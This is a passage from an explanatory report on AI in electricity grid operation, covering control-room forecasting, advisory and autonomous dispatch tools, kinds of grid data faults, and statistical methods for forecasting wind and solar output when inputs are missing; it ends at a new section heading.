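# AI in electricity grid operation with incomplete data: reliability and human oversight

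## What does AI do in running a power grid, and what data does it depend on?

An electricity grid links power plants, batteries and customers through high-voltage transmission lines and lower-voltage distribution networks. The system operator is the organisation that balances supply and demand on the grid and keeps its equipment within safe limits. Its control-room staff, called operators, have used computers since the 1960s. More recently, system operators have added machine learning, software that derives its rules from past data, mainly to forecast demand and wind and solar output. Some also use AI to recommend actions to operators, and a few let it carry out narrow tasks without a person's approval.

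All of this depends on grid measurements, which have gaps. Sensors fail, communication links drop out, many local networks have hardly any instruments, and neighbouring companies keep their data separate. The harm from a gap depends on what the control room uses the data for.

### Balance, frequency and voltage

The wires of a grid store almost no energy, so power plants and batteries must supply electricity at the moment customers use it. If a large plant fails and supply falls 1,000 megawatts (MW) short, the remaining generators at first cover the difference with energy from their heavy spinning rotors, which slows the rotors down. Their speed sets the frequency of the grid's alternating current, so the frequency also falls below its normal level, which is 50 cycles per second (50 hertz) in Europe and most of Asia and Africa, and 60 in North America. Too much supply pushes the frequency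 up. An interconnected grid has nearly the same frequency everywhere, so operators can use this one number to tell whether the whole system is in balance.

Voltage, roughly the electrical pressure at one point of the network, varies by location. It drops where lines carry heavy loads or where nearby plants give too little support, so it can approach a dangerous level around one city while the grid's frequency stays at exactly 50 hertz. If frequency or voltage strays too far, power plants and other equipment disconnect to protect themselves, which can make the original problem worse. The last defence is load shedding, which means deliberately disconnecting customers to protect the rest of the grid. Operators can order it, or automatic relays can trigger it. In continental Europe, those relays begin to act when frequency falls to about 49 hertz.

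Most imbalances are far smaller than that. Swissgrid (2026), the Swiss system operator, traces them to inaccurate forecasts of weather or consumption, short-notice changes at power plants, and unusual flows on the international grid.

### The work of a control room

Days ahead, staff forecast hourly demand, plan which slow-starting plants should run, and decide whether a line can go out of service for maintenance. They also arrange reserve, the spare capacity that covers forecast errors and equipment failures. Each evening they check whether the next day's plan is safe. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes such a check at TenneT, the Dutch transmission system operator, where staff combine a grid model with the next day's power forecasts and look for lines that would overload.

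Within the day, the main task is dispatch, which means deciding how much each power plant, battery or controllable load should produce or consume. Grid operators use software for this because of the scale. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) serves more than 27 million customers from about 1,250 generating units, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), its review of where it uses these methods and where it might. Its dispatch program runs about every five minutes and looks for the cheapest combination of plants that meets demand without overloading a line.

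Between those runs, automatic generation control sends power plants new output targets every few seconds to correct small imbalances. Turbine governors and protective relays act even faster, using local measurements and no instruction from the control room. Grids relied on this kind of automatic control long before they used AI. Engineers could write down and test each rule of that older automation, which is much harder to do with a model that has learned its behaviour from data.

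### One reading, from substation to power plant

A hypothetical transmission line can safely carry 250 MW and now carries about 206 MW. Instruments at the substation scale the line's current and voltage down to levels that electronics can handle, and a small computer converts them to digital values and records which switches are open or closed. These measurements and switch positions are the control room's telemetry. They usually arrive through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), a system that collects them every few seconds and passes them to the energy management system, the control room's software for displaying, analysing and controlling the grid.

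A raw meter reading is probably a little wrong, so a program called the state estimator compares measurements from across the grid and computes the most likely voltages and flows. For example, if a meter at one end of a line reports 212 MW, but the meters at the far end and at neighbouring substations agree with one another only if the flow is nearer 206 MW, the estimate is 206 MW. The state estimator needs the grid's topology, meaning which lines, transformers and switches are connected at that moment. It also needs enough measurements to determine the grid's state, a condition engineers call observability.

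The next step is contingency analysis, which repeatedly calculates what would happen if a line, transformer or power plant failed. Suppose a parallel line carries 108 MW, half of which would shift onto our line if the parallel one failed. The flow on our line would then be 206 + 54 = 260 MW, 10 MW over the limit. Nothing is overloaded yet, but the grid has to survive the next failure without operators having time to react, so the dispatch program must act now to prevent the possible overload.

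It can do that by moving production from one plant to another. Suppose 40% of any change in plant A's output would show up on the endangered line after the failure, while changes at plant B would not affect it. Lowering A by 25 MW and raising B by 25 MW would then reduce the line's load after the failure by 10 MW (0.4 × 25). Plant A receives a new target, say 375 MW if it was producing 400, and its own control system turns the output down.

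Now suppose the estimate is 20 MW too low. The calculated flow after a failure is then 240 MW, so the dispatch program makes no correction and plant A stays at 400 MW. No alarm sounds, because every program has worked as designed.

ERCOT's staff found that erroneous inputs to the dispatch program caused most of the pricing anomalies in its real-time market, and that some problems could go undetected for more than six months. ERCOT reports no outages from these anomalies, but the program that sets prices also sets power plants' output. In August 2025, ERCOT was developing a tool that combines statistical tests with machine learning to find such errors and trace their causes faster than its existing rule-based checks.

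AI is used mostly at the start and end of this process. AI forecasts feed the planning and dispatch programs, and advisory tools help operators respond to the overloads that contingency analysis predicts. The calculations in between still rely largely on power flow equations and conventional optimisation. ERCOT, for instance, lists speeding up its grid-security optimisation and flagging telemetry that does not match its source as potential uses of machine learning.

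### Forecasting: routine use

*The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*, from the engineering association CIGRE, identifies five uses that were relatively mature and of wide interest: forecasting renewable energy, assessing whether the grid would stay stable after a disturbance, managing alarms and reports, inspecting equipment from images, and relieving overloaded lines. It draws on questionnaires, published cases and an international survey by a CIGRE working group, which ran from late 2022 to early 2023 and reached 109 participants in 26 countries, including 58 system operators. Surveys of the field go out of date quickly, and forecasting has since gone furthest into daily operation.

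In Great Britain, the National Energy System Operator (NESO) uses a solar forecasting tool called Quartz Solar. Conventional weather models update only every few hours and can miss clouds that move in between updates. Quartz Solar adds live satellite images and refines its forecast minute by minute. Open Climate Fix's *National Energy System Operator adopts AI solar forecasting to save £30m* (2025) reports that the tool is 2.8 times as accurate as NESO's earlier tools and saves £30 million or more a year. Open Climate Fix developed the tool, so these are the supplier's own figures, but a NESO executive confirms in the same announcement that the control room uses it.

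ERCOT forecasts how much energy its batteries will hold and how much power large flexible customers will draw, two quantities that hardly mattered to a grid a decade ago. It produces each forecast for the next two hours in five-minute steps, and for the next day and the next week in hourly steps. Each forecast averages the predictions of seven kinds of model. A separate neural network provides an additional forecast for some extreme weather conditions. This is sensible, since an average of models trained mostly on ordinary days is least reliable in extreme weather.

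India's national system operator, Grid-India, has built a portal with the country's meteorological department that forecasts electricity demand for the whole country, its regions and its states. According to Power Line's *Rise of AI* (2026), the forecasts range from the same day to a month ahead, with special forecasts for unusual days. The portal uses Random Forest and XGBoost, standard models that combine many simple decision trees and are much smaller than the language models that most people now think of as AI.

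A forecast does not switch anything itself, but when it feeds a schedule it can affect many plants before a person has any reason to question it. Open Climate Fix describes Quartz Solar as part of NESO's work from day-ahead scheduling to real-time control. If the forecast overestimates solar power by 2,000 MW, the reserve has to cover the difference.

### Advisory mode: a person decides

In advisory mode, the AI recommends actions and a person decides whether to take them. TenneT's GridOptions tool is among the best documented examples. It searches for ways to relieve overloaded lines by changing the grid's topology, which means reconnecting lines inside substations so that power takes a different route. This costs far less than paying power plants to change their output, but there are so many possible combinations that operators can explore only a few by hand.

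The first version covers a part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid with nine controllable substations, in an area where many solar parks want connections. The method has several steps:

- A fast approximate calculation works out the flows for every permitted topology at every time step of the next day, both with all equipment working and after each possible failure.
- A filter keeps the topologies that stay within limits for long stretches, so that operators will not have to switch all day.
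- The program then links these into daily schedules. It gives different weights to low line loading, few switching actions and simple layouts, and finds the best schedule for each set of weights.
- It groups similar schedules and keeps about 20 to 30 varied ones, which a full power-flow simulation checks before operators see them.

Viebahn and colleagues report that fairly simple schedules often cut the loading of congested lines by 10–20%. They also found that producing a new set of plans every evening would take too long to compute and would overload the people who had to understand them. In its first deployment, the tool therefore tested a fixed shortlist of strategies against each new day, and staff revised the list perhaps once a month. The industry uses the term "AI" broadly, and the paper applies it to this tool even though the method is search and optimisation, with machine learning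 mentioned as a possible way to speed it up.

Other system operators are trying similar tools. NESO counted 13 transmission operators in Europe, Asia and the United States where software for optimising topology was partly developed and in operation, but judged the technology to be at an early stage. In eastern China, dispatchers at State Grid Jiaxing use an assistant called Qihang, which flags anomalies, places voice calls and drafts work tickets. China Daily (2025) describes a dispatcher using it to handle a tripped line. The Delft University thesis *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* notes that the first AI decision tools in transmission control rooms, including GridOptions, still only assist human operators.

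PJM runs the largest grid in the United States. Its chief strategy officer, Khan (2026), writes in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* that PJM is not talking about autonomous operation and that the operator's discretion matters more than ever. (An RTO, or regional transmission organisation, is a kind of system operator.) He thinks AI could help to plan outages, improve forecasts and check how well power plants follow dispatch. The tool he names as already in use does office work, reviewing applications from new power plants that want to connect to the grid.

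### Closed-loop mode: the software acts

In closed-loop mode, the AI's output takes effect without a person approving each action. The clearest case in routine use is Swissgrid's "Optimizer Autopilot". When supply and demand in Switzerland don't match, Swissgrid activates control energy, paying power plants or other providers to produce more or less at short notice. The Optimizer predicts how much will be needed, picks the cheapest offers and activates them. Operators oversee the process and regularly check the results.

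Swissgrid's Optimizer started as an advisory tool, and operators hardly used it. Consulting it took time, and people who had activated control energy for decades saw no reason why a machine should do it better. Swissgrid brought interns into the control centre to raise the usage rate, then turned the tool into an autopilot between January and May 2025. This suggests that advisory mode is not always the safe choice, because a recommendation offers no protection if nobody has time to read it. However, Swissgrid automated only a narrow task, choosing among offers that providers had already made, and this account of the tool's success comes from Swissgrid, which owns it.

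In a Chinese trial, the software also switches lines. State Grid Zhejiang is testing a dispatch agent in Xinchang County that it built with reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns by trial and error from rewards. One day in June, solar output rose enough to send power backwards through the local network. Xinhua reports that the agent ended the reverse flow by ordering hydropower units to stop and reconfiguring two 35-kilovolt and three 10-kilovolt lines. The report describes only this success and does not cover how often the agent errs or what happens when its data are wrong.

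India has similar plans. Down To Earth's *India to deploy AI for real-time grid risk detection* reports that the national control centre would get systems that detect risks before a fault and automatically trigger corrective actions or alerts, with regional and state centres to follow. Only an alert leaves the decision to a person, so it matters a great deal which of the two the designers choose for each event.

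### Utilities and research in the United States

American utilities, the companies that run local networks and serve customers, use AI more widely outside control rooms than in them. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* lists forecasting electricity demand and weather, trimming trees along power lines, and coordinating small generators and flexible customers. Nobody seems to have a full inventory of these uses. In September 2026 New York's utility regulator ordered electric, gas and water companies to describe every use of AI in their operations within 60 days. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) finds that results that are uneven or impossible to audit hold back wider use. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done.

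The more ambitious tools are still in research. The Genesis Mission, a US Department of Energy programme that applies AI to science and energy, selected nearly 300 projects across all fields in its first round in July 2026 (US Department of Energy, *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected*, 2026). For the grid, the programme aims to improve cost and reliability by up to 10% (Control Design, *Energy Department announces 26 Genesis Mission science and technology challenges*). The tools it funds include real-time support for operators (Larson, *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, 2026).

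Brookhaven Lab leads one of the larger grid projects, which has three years and $14.2 million to build a foundation model, a large model that others can adapt to many tasks. The project aims to simulate a billion scenarios in 24 hours, mainly to study where the grid can take new customers. This is planning work, so people have months to notice an error. Closer to live operation, NESO's *The Volta programme* describes innovation projects on dispatch with Tapestry, a venture of Google's parent company Alphabet. A system operator can test such tools in shadow mode, where the AI runs on live data but staff only record its output and compare it with what happened.

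### Five ways in which grid data fall short

ERCOT has better archives of meter, telemetry and market data than most of the world's system operators. In its own review, it nevertheless describes much of its data as "incomplete, inconsistent, dispersed, and difficult to access", and argues that fixing this should be the top priority. Complaints of this kind cover five different faults, which need different remedies.

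**Sparse data** come from a network with too few sensors, such as the low-voltage lines that run along streets. Engineers designed these lines for power that flows one way, from a transformer to homes, and sized the cables for the worst case, so they did not need measurements. A large distribution company may own hundreds of thousands of street-level transformers, and fitting each with an instrument and a data link would be very expensive. Rooftop solar panels and electric cars have made the old design assumptions less reliable, but these lines still have too few sensors. ERCOT suggests using machine learning to detect small generators that are not measured directly, by looking for dips in a substation's load when prices rise.

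Grids in poorer countries often have the same problem at higher voltages too. Equipment and communications cost much the same everywhere, but a utility that collects payment for only part of its electricity has little to spend on them. India, for example, lost more than 36% of its electricity to line losses, theft, billing errors and unpaid bills in 2002. The share has since fallen to 16.12%, and the country is now installing 250 million smart meters, according to Asia Clean Energy Forum's *AI Powered ATC Loss Monitoring* (2026). With conventional monitoring, utilities discover losses weeks or months after they occur. Smart meters will help them find losses sooner and forecast demand. The meters will help less with second-by-second control, since they typically record consumption in blocks of 15 or 30 minutes and send the data later.

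**Missing data** is data that should have arrived but did not. If the communication link to the substation in the earlier example breaks, the 206 MW reading will be blank. The state estimator can often work around one blank using readings from neighbouring meters. A forecasting model that requires a value there needs a substitute. Filling the gap with an estimate, which statisticians call imputation, introduces its own errors.

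**Stale data** have stopped updating but still look valid. If the substation's computer freezes at 206 MW while the real flow climbs to 240 MW, the screen still shows a plausible number. In this respect a stale reading is more dangerous than a missing one, because a blank is easier to notice.

**Contradictory data** are readings that cannot all be true. The line's switch may be reported as open, which would mean no flow, while the meter beside it shows 206 MW. If the switch reading is wrong and the software accepts it, the software removes a working line from its model of the grid, and every later contingency calculation uses the wrong network.

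**Fragmented data** exist but are held by different companies, or by different departments of the same company. The system operator may see a factory with its own generators only as a single connection point, without seeing the individual machines. ERCOT calls such sites private use networks and would like to predict their behaviour from the data available at the connection point. ERCOT's own records are also on separate systems, and staff in one department may lack access to another's database. The obstacles are ownership, confidentiality and incompatible formats, so better sensors would not solve the problem. Britain is trying to remove these obstacles with a shared data infrastructure for the whole energy sector. NESO's *Digitalisation Strategy and Action Plan* (2026) reports that NESO has been appointed interim coordinator of that infrastructure.

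## What happens to a forecast when some of its inputs are missing?

Engineers usually train and test a forecasting model on complete records, but some inputs may be missing when a forecast is due. *Learning Data-Driven Uncertainty Set Partitions for Robust and Adaptive Energy Forecasting* (Stratigakos and Andrianesis, 2025) gives the common reasons: equipment fails, weather data come out late, and some measurements reach the forecaster only after the event. A cyberattack can have the same effect. The model must still produce a forecast in time for the next dispatch run. Even if the model was trained on a long and complete record, that forecast can be badly wrong, depending on what the software substitutes for the missing input.

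### One lost reading

The forecast for a 100 MW wind farm might be 0.8 times its latest measured output plus 0.2 times a weather-based estimate. The farm is producing 80 MW and the weather-based estimate is 70 MW, so the forecast is 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 70 = 78 MW. Then the communication link fails and the latest output measurement does not arrive.

| Substitute for the lost 80 MW reading | Calculation | Forecast | Change |
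|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 70 | 14 MW | −64 MW |
| Long-run mean of 35 MW | 0.8 × 35 + 0.2 × 70 | 42 MW | −36 MW |
| Last reading that did arrive, 75 MW | 0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 70 | 74 MW | −4 MW |
| No substitute, weather estimate alone | 1.0 × 70 | 70 MW | −8 MW |

Zero is the worst value to substitute for a missing wind power reading. A substituted zero is also hard to spot, because wind farms produce nothing on calm days. *ZTFed-MAS2S* (2025), a method for repairing wind power records, therefore marks each gap with a special value that software cannot confuse with a true zero.

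*Short-Term Wind Power Forecasting under Data Loss Conditions* (Pham, Ngo and Do, 2025) measured how replacing missing data with zeros affected forecasts for a 4 MW turbine in southern Vietnam. The forecasts came from a neural network that uses the previous 24 hours of data. With nothing missing, its root-mean-square error (a typical error that gives extra weight to large misses) was 16.79% of the turbine's capacity. Zeros in place of 12 missing hours raised the error to 23.43%, and zeros for all 24 hours raised it to 32.07%. A 28-hour gap did not raise it further, because the network uses only 24 hours of data. The test covered only a few days at one turbine. The paper also reports that a better way of filling the gap brought the error back to 16.80% with all 24 hours missing. This is hard to believe of a real data outage, because it would mean that a day of measurements adds almost nothing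 to the forecast's accuracy.

A 64 MW error at one farm hardly matters to a large grid, and the errors of many farms partly cancel if they have separate causes, but not if every farm loses its data at once, for example because all the readings pass through one server that fails. For a 2,000 MW fleet of twenty such farms, filling the gaps with zeros would then make the forecast 20 × 64 = 1,280 MW too low. Belgium's offshore wind fleet is about this size, at 2,262 MW according to *Probabilistic Prediction Markets with Intermittent Contributions* (2025). Averaging several models, as ERCOT does, gives little protection if they all need the lost readings.

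A forecast that is too low is expensive, because the system operator schedules other plants to produce power that the wind will supply anyway. A forecast that is too high can leave the grid short. Suppose that on a calm day the farm is producing 5 MW and the weather points to 10 MW. The correct forecast is 6 MW, but if the long-run mean of 35 MW replaces the lost reading, the forecast rises to 30 MW. That is 24 MW too high for this farm and 480 MW too high across the fleet.

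### How often data go missing, and when

Tawn, Browell and Dinwoodie, in *Missing Data in Wind Farm Time Series* (2020), examined two years of records from 30 European wind farms. The median farm lacked 2.70% of its power readings and 1.57% of its wind speed readings, but some lacked more than 30%, and the worst lacked 36%. Gaps lasted three hours on average, with about 48 hours of good data between them, and the longest lasted 29 days. Solar records can be worse. Pashmchi, Benoit and Kanagawa, in *Predictive Uncertainty in Short-Term PV Forecasting under Missing Data* (2026), cite earlier work in which more than 10% of the data were missing and gaps lasted for weeks or months.

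The timing of the gaps matters as much as their number. Statisticians distinguish three cases, with rather confusing names:

- Data are **missing completely at random** if the chance of a gap has nothing to do with any of the values. A meter that breaks down from old age is an example.
- They are **missing at random** if the chance depends only on values that someone did record. For instance, a farm's link might fail more often in hot weather, while a thermometer nearby keeps working.
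- They are **missing not at random** if the chance depends on the missing value itself, even after allowing for everything on record.

Let *m* show which values are missing, and split the data *x* into an observed part *x*(obs) and a missing part *x*(mis). The probability of the gaps, P(*m* | *x*), equals P(*m*) in the first case and P(*m* | *x*(obs)) in the second. In the third, it depends on *x*(mis) even after accounting for *x*(obs).

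Tawn and colleagues argue that wind data belong to the third case. Crews schedule maintenance for times of low wind and cancel it when the wind is too strong to work safely. Grid operators are more likely to order a farm to cut its output (curtailment) when it is running near full power and the lines cannot carry everything. Gaps therefore cluster at unusually low and unusually high output. To test this, they added a yes-or-no variable to their regression for each input, showing whether the reading was missing. If gaps were unrelated to output, this variable should rarely be statistically significant, but on average it was significant 60.8% of the time.

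Other researchers assume that gaps are unrelated to the missing values. Wen, Pinson and colleagues do so in *Tackling Missing Values in Probabilistic Wind Power Forecasting* (2024), because most gaps come from sensor and communication failures. The European records give this view some support. Such failures affected 5.32% of power readings on average, compared with 2.89% for curtailment and 0.57% for maintenance. Curtailment gaps are also unusual because the meter is working, but analysts discard its readings because they do not show what the wind could have produced. However, failures can also depend on the weather. Meng, Guo and Zhao note in *Probabilistic Wind Power Forecasting with Missing Data Tolerance* (2026) that offshore farms often lose communications in difficult weather, which is when a system operator most needs the data.

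Most studies test methods for handling missing inputs by deleting readings at random from a complete record. A method that does well in such a test may be less reliable in a storm, which can change power output and cut the data link at the same time.

### Filling the gap

The simplest remedy is imputation, which replaces the missing input with an estimate so that the original model can run unchanged. According to Stratigakos and Andrianesis, the standard practice in the wind industry is to carry the last measured value forward. This works well for a single missed reading, because a wind farm's output seldom changes much in 15 minutes. Over a three-hour gap, however, it means knowingly giving the model out-of-date data.

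More elaborate methods estimate the missing value from other inputs. Data from neighbouring wind farms are especially useful because the same weather passes over all of them. *Legendre Memory Unit with A Multi-Slice Compensation Model* (2026) tested runs of 5, 10 and 15 missing wind speed values. Accuracy fell as the gaps grew, but much less when the method used data from a cluster of farms than when it used one farm alone. Using neighbours' data helps only if their owners share it and it still arrives.

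Tawn and colleagues took complete records from ten British wind farms, deleted chosen inputs, and compared two ways of forecasting 2.5 hours ahead. One used regression to estimate the missing inputs from the remaining ones, and the other fitted a new forecasting model that did without them. The new model's forecasts were better, probably because the estimates added another source of error. Most of the increase in forecast error came from losing the most recent reading. Longer gaps increased the error further, but each additional missing reading had a smaller effect.

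### A separate model for every pattern of gaps

If refitting a model works better than filling in a missing input, an engineer could prepare a refitted model in advance for every combination of present and missing inputs. This is easy for the wind farm in the example, where two inputs give four combinations: both present, only the output, only the weather estimate, or neither. The model for only the weather estimate gives the 70 MW forecast in the table's last row.

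Each additional input doubles the number of possible patterns of missing inputs, because every existing pattern can occur with or without the new input. So *n* inputs give 2ⁿ patterns. Ten inputs give 1,024, which is manageable, but 24 inputs, a modest number for a group of wind farms, give 16,777,216. Training a separate model for each of those patterns would take 194 days at one second per model.

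Fitting a new model only when a gap appears avoids this, and Tawn and colleagues found it fast enough for their linear models. It is less practical for a large neural network that must deliver a forecast within minutes. There can also be too little data, because if the historical record itself has gaps, some patterns will have occurred too rarely to train a model on them (Wen, 2023, *Probabilistic wind power forecasting resilient to missing values*).

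### Training for the worst loss of inputs

Robust regression replaces the many models with one that can tolerate the loss of some inputs. During training, the software looks for the loss that would hurt the forecast most, and adjusts the model to limit that damage. Stratigakos and Andrianesis write the objective as

min over θ of [ max over α in U of (1/N) Σ ℓ( yᵢ, f(xᵢ(α); θ) ) ]

with U = { α ∈ {0,1}ⁿ : α₁ + α₂ + … + αₙ ≤ γ }

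Here θ is the model's weights and f is its forecast. The sum runs over N past cases, where yᵢ is the actual output and xᵢ the inputs. The function ℓ is the penalty for an error, such as its square. Each αⱼ is 1 if input j is missing and 0 if it is present, and xᵢ(α) is the inputs with the missing ones set to zero. The engineer chooses γ, the largest number of inputs that may be missing at once. The inner part finds the most harmful pattern of missing inputs for a given set of weights, and the outer part picks the weights that make this worst case least harmful.

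With n inputs, there are up to 2ⁿ patterns of missing inputs, too many to check individually. The training program instead tries removing each input in turn and leaves out the one whose removal raises the error most. It repeats this until γ inputs are gone or the error stops rising. Then it adjusts the model's weights to reduce the error for that pattern and starts the search again.

A model designed to tolerate missing inputs makes less use of its best information on ordinary days, when nothing is missing. In the wind farm example, a weight of 0.8 on the latest output turns a lost reading of 80 MW into a 64 MW error. A weight of 0.1 would reduce the error to 8 MW, but the model would then rely almost entirely on the weather estimate, even when the better information, the latest output, is available. When the robust model in the 2025 study used one set of weights for all patterns of missing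 data, it too nearly ignored the wind farms' measurements and relied on the weather forecast, which was always present.

An earlier version of the method nevertheless performed better than imputation and nearly as well as refitting a model without the missing inputs. In *Towards Resilient Energy Forecasting*, Stratigakos, Andrianesis and colleagues (2024) tested it on electricity prices, demand, and wind and solar output.

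### Weights that adapt to what is available

A less conservative model changes its weights when an input is missing. Stratigakos and Andrianesis replace the fixed weights w with w + Dα, where D is a table of corrections learned in training. If nothing is missing, α is zero and the ordinary weights apply. If input j is missing, column j of D adjusts the weights on the other inputs. For the wind farm, losing the latest output would add 0.8 to the weight on the weather estimate, raising it from 0.2 to 1.0, and the forecast would be 70 MW. This one table replaces a separate model for each pattern of missing inputs, but it can only approximate those models because it adds up the effects of losing each input on its own.

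To get closer, the method also divides the patterns of missing inputs into a small number of groups and trains separate weights for each. It first splits the patterns by whether the input whose loss does the most harm is present or missing. Then it splits whichever group has the largest difference between its best and worst cases.

The researchers tested this on 2018 data from eight neighbouring wind farms in northern New York State, with a total capacity of 1,127 MW. The inputs were the three latest 15-minute readings from each farm, 24 in all, plus a weather-based forecast that they assumed would always arrive. They forecast the output of one 100 MW farm between 15 minutes and four hours ahead. With no data missing, the linear model's root-mean-square error was 2.58% for forecasts 15 minutes ahead.

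They then deleted readings at random, varying how often gaps began and how long they lasted. When each gap lasted a single 15-minute period, carrying the last value forward gave the best results, and the adaptive model did nearly as well. When gaps lasted longer, imputation did much worse and the adaptive model with ten groups did best.

In the harshest test, a working reading had a 20% chance of disappearing in each 15-minute period, and a missing one had a 90% chance of staying missing. Gaps lasted two and a half hours on average, close to the three hours at real farms, but about two-thirds of the readings were missing at any moment, far more than at the worst of the 30 European farms. The adaptive model needed only two groups to beat imputation. Its error for forecasts 15 minutes ahead fell from 16.06% with one group to 7.51% with 20 and 7.43% with 100.

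This small number of groups is enough because only a few readings matter much. The first split was on the latest output of the farm being forecast, and the second was on the latest output of a neighbouring farm whose production closely follows it. A utility with little money for data links could use this kind of analysis to decide which ones to duplicate.

The benefit shrinks for forecasts further ahead. In the harshest test, missing data added 5.56 percentage points to the ten-group model's error at 15 minutes but only 1.71 points at four hours, since the weather forecast matters more by then. That result depends on the weather forecast arriving. If one failure cuts off both the measurements and the weather data, the model has no remaining inputs to adapt to.

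These methods also require a record of which readings are missing. A frozen meter that keeps sending 80 MW counts as present, so the weights do not change.

### Treating the gap and the forecast alike

Joint generative models treat missing readings and tomorrow's output alike, as unknown numbers to estimate from the available data. They learn how all the quantities vary together, rather than learning to predict output from a full set of inputs.

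In Wen and colleagues' version, a neural network first learns this joint pattern from records that may themselves have gaps. To make a forecast, it generates many complete scenarios, each with values for the missing inputs and for the future output. It gives more weight to scenarios that agree with the readings that did arrive, and draws a new sample according to those weights. The future outputs in this sample are the forecast. Mathematically, this averages over every plausible value of the missing inputs, an operation called marginalisation:

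p(future output | observed inputs) = ∫ p(future output, missing inputs | observed inputs) d(missing inputs)

For the wind farm, the model might have learned that when the weather data indicate 70 MW, output is usually between 55 and 85 MW. It would use that whole range to produce a spread of possible outputs, whereas imputation would pick a single value. An earlier method, in *Wind energy forecasting with missing values within a fully conditional specification framework* (2022), did the same but used a separate model for each variable, which made training slow.

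The weak point is the assumption that gaps do not depend on the missing values. Wen tested it on hourly data from a wind farm in South Carolina, using three kinds of gap: 20% of readings deleted at random, random blocks of 5 to 30 hours, and every reading above 87% of capacity. The third kind might occur if an attacker cut the data whenever the wind was strong. The table shows the results for forecasts one hour ahead, using a score that measures how far the forecast range of outcomes was from the actual outcome, so a lower score is better.

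| Method | Random gaps | Blocks | High outputs missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill the gap, then forecast (three versions) | 7.5–7.8 | 7.2–7.4 | 6.6–7.1 |
| Joint model | 6.9 | 6.6 | 6.4 |
| Wen's adaptive model | 7.2 | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Reference model with complete data | 6.9 | 6.3 | 6.0 |

Wen's own model resembles the adaptive one above, but it adjusts constant terms in the network instead of the weights and makes no assumption about why data are missing. The joint model was slightly better with random gaps and worse when the high outputs were missing. The differences are modest, and every method's result in the last column looks better than it should because deleting the high outputs also removed them from the scoring. The test therefore does not measure how well any model forecasts the windy hours.

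### Do prediction intervals widen when data vanish?

A system operator needs to know how wrong a forecast might be to decide how much reserve to hold. Many forecasts therefore come with a prediction interval, a range that should contain the actual output a stated share of the time. A 90% interval has correct coverage if it contains the output 90% of the time. A narrow interval is more useful than a wide one, but only if its coverage is correct. When an important input is missing, the forecaster knows less, so the interval should be wider.

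With ordinary imputation it does not. The model receives a guess, handles it as a measurement, and gives an interval as narrow as if every meter were working. Pashmchi and colleagues correct this with multiple imputation. Their method fills each gap several times with different plausible values, makes a forecast from each, and combines the results with a formula known as Rubin's rule:

total variance = W + (1 + 1/B) × V

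W is the average variance of the individual forecasts, the uncertainty that would exist even with complete data. V is the variance between the forecasts, which comes from not knowing the missing value. B is the number of fills.

Suppose the wind farm's forecast has a standard deviation of 5 MW when all data arrive, so W is 25. The latest output is missing, and five plausible values are 60, 65, 70, 75 and 80 MW. With the weather estimate at 70 MW, these values give forecasts of 62, 66, 70, 74 and 78 MW. The forecasts have a mean of 70 and a variance of 40. The total variance is 25 + 1.2 × 40 = 73, so the standard deviation is about 8.5 MW. The 95% interval (1.96 standard deviations either way) runs from 53 to 87 MW. Filling the gap with 70 MW alone would have produced the same central forecast but an interval of only 60 to 80 MW, and the system operator might have held too little reserve.

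Pashmchi and colleagues tested imputation, which fills gaps with estimated values, on a year of hourly solar data from industrial sites in Čačak, Serbia. They removed whole weeks of power readings, 29.5% of the total, to imitate a failed inverter or sensor, then filled the gaps with values drawn from outputs recorded under similar sunlight. Filling each gap once (single imputation) gave forecast intervals that were too narrow. Filling it several times (multiple imputation) improved the intervals' coverage and left the central forecast about as accurate. The method still needs sunlight measurements, so it would not help if the whole site stopped sending data.

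Wen's tests showed the same fault in wind forecasts. The methods that filled gaps before forecasting had noticeably wrong coverage. Among them, DeepAR, a widely used neural network, had the narrowest and least reliable intervals. The joint model's coverage was close to correct when the gaps were random, but clearly wrong when the high outputs were missing.

The 2026 study by Meng and colleagues is the broadest comparison. It uses five-minute data from 2018 to 2020 for a 119.4 MW wind farm in South Australia, with 5% to 50% of readings deleted completely at random, both in training and in use. Their neural network fills each gap with its own median forecast, the value it estimates output has a 50% chance of exceeding. Training penalizes errors in these medians as well as in the forecast range, so the network gets better at filling gaps and forecasting together. The study compares this network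 with seven alternatives, four of which fill the gaps in a separate first step.

Averaged over all the missing rates, the new method's probabilities for the next five minutes were off by 2.97 percentage points, compared with 3.22 for an adaptive method of the kind Wen proposed and 12.8 for straight-line interpolation followed by a forecast. On a score that combines coverage and width, the new method beat the best alternative by 5.8% at five minutes ahead, 6.7% at half an hour and 15.7% at an hour.

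When less than 15% of the data was missing, however, most of the alternatives were nearly as reliable, including most of those that filled the gaps first. The typical European farm is missing less than 3% of its readings, so a simple way of filling the gaps is probably good enough most of the time, and the more complex methods are worth using mainly at badly connected sites and in long outages.

The results also show that the new method's intervals become less reliable further ahead. Their average width shrank from 0.0365 at five minutes ahead to 0.0276 at an hour (on a scale where 1 is the farm's full range of output), although output is harder to predict an hour ahead. Over the same range, the error in the stated probabilities grew from 2.97 to 5.04 points. A likely reason is that the network forecasts one step at a time and feeds each median back in as if it were a measurement, so the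 uncertainty of one step does not carry over to the next. Single imputation has the same fault when it fills in missing past values. Meng and colleagues count narrower intervals as an advantage, but a system operator should not do so when setting reserve for the next hour.

Average coverage can also hide the problem. Suppose data are missing 5% of the time, and the 90% interval contains the actual output only half the time during those gaps. If coverage is 92.1% the rest of the time, the overall figure is still 0.95 × 92.1% + 0.05 × 50% ≈ 90%, and the forecast looks well calibrated. A utility should therefore measure coverage separately for periods with missing inputs and, within those periods, for long gaps and for failures that affect many sites at once. It could also use those figures to decide how long a gap may last before a fallback takes over.

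## Can demand be forecast where records are short or incomplete?

Engineers can prepare a forecasting model for inputs that go missing during use, but correcting what the model learned from a poor training record is harder. Some utilities have only a few months of usable data, and others have long records that omit some of the electricity their customers wanted or used.

### When the meters record a shortage

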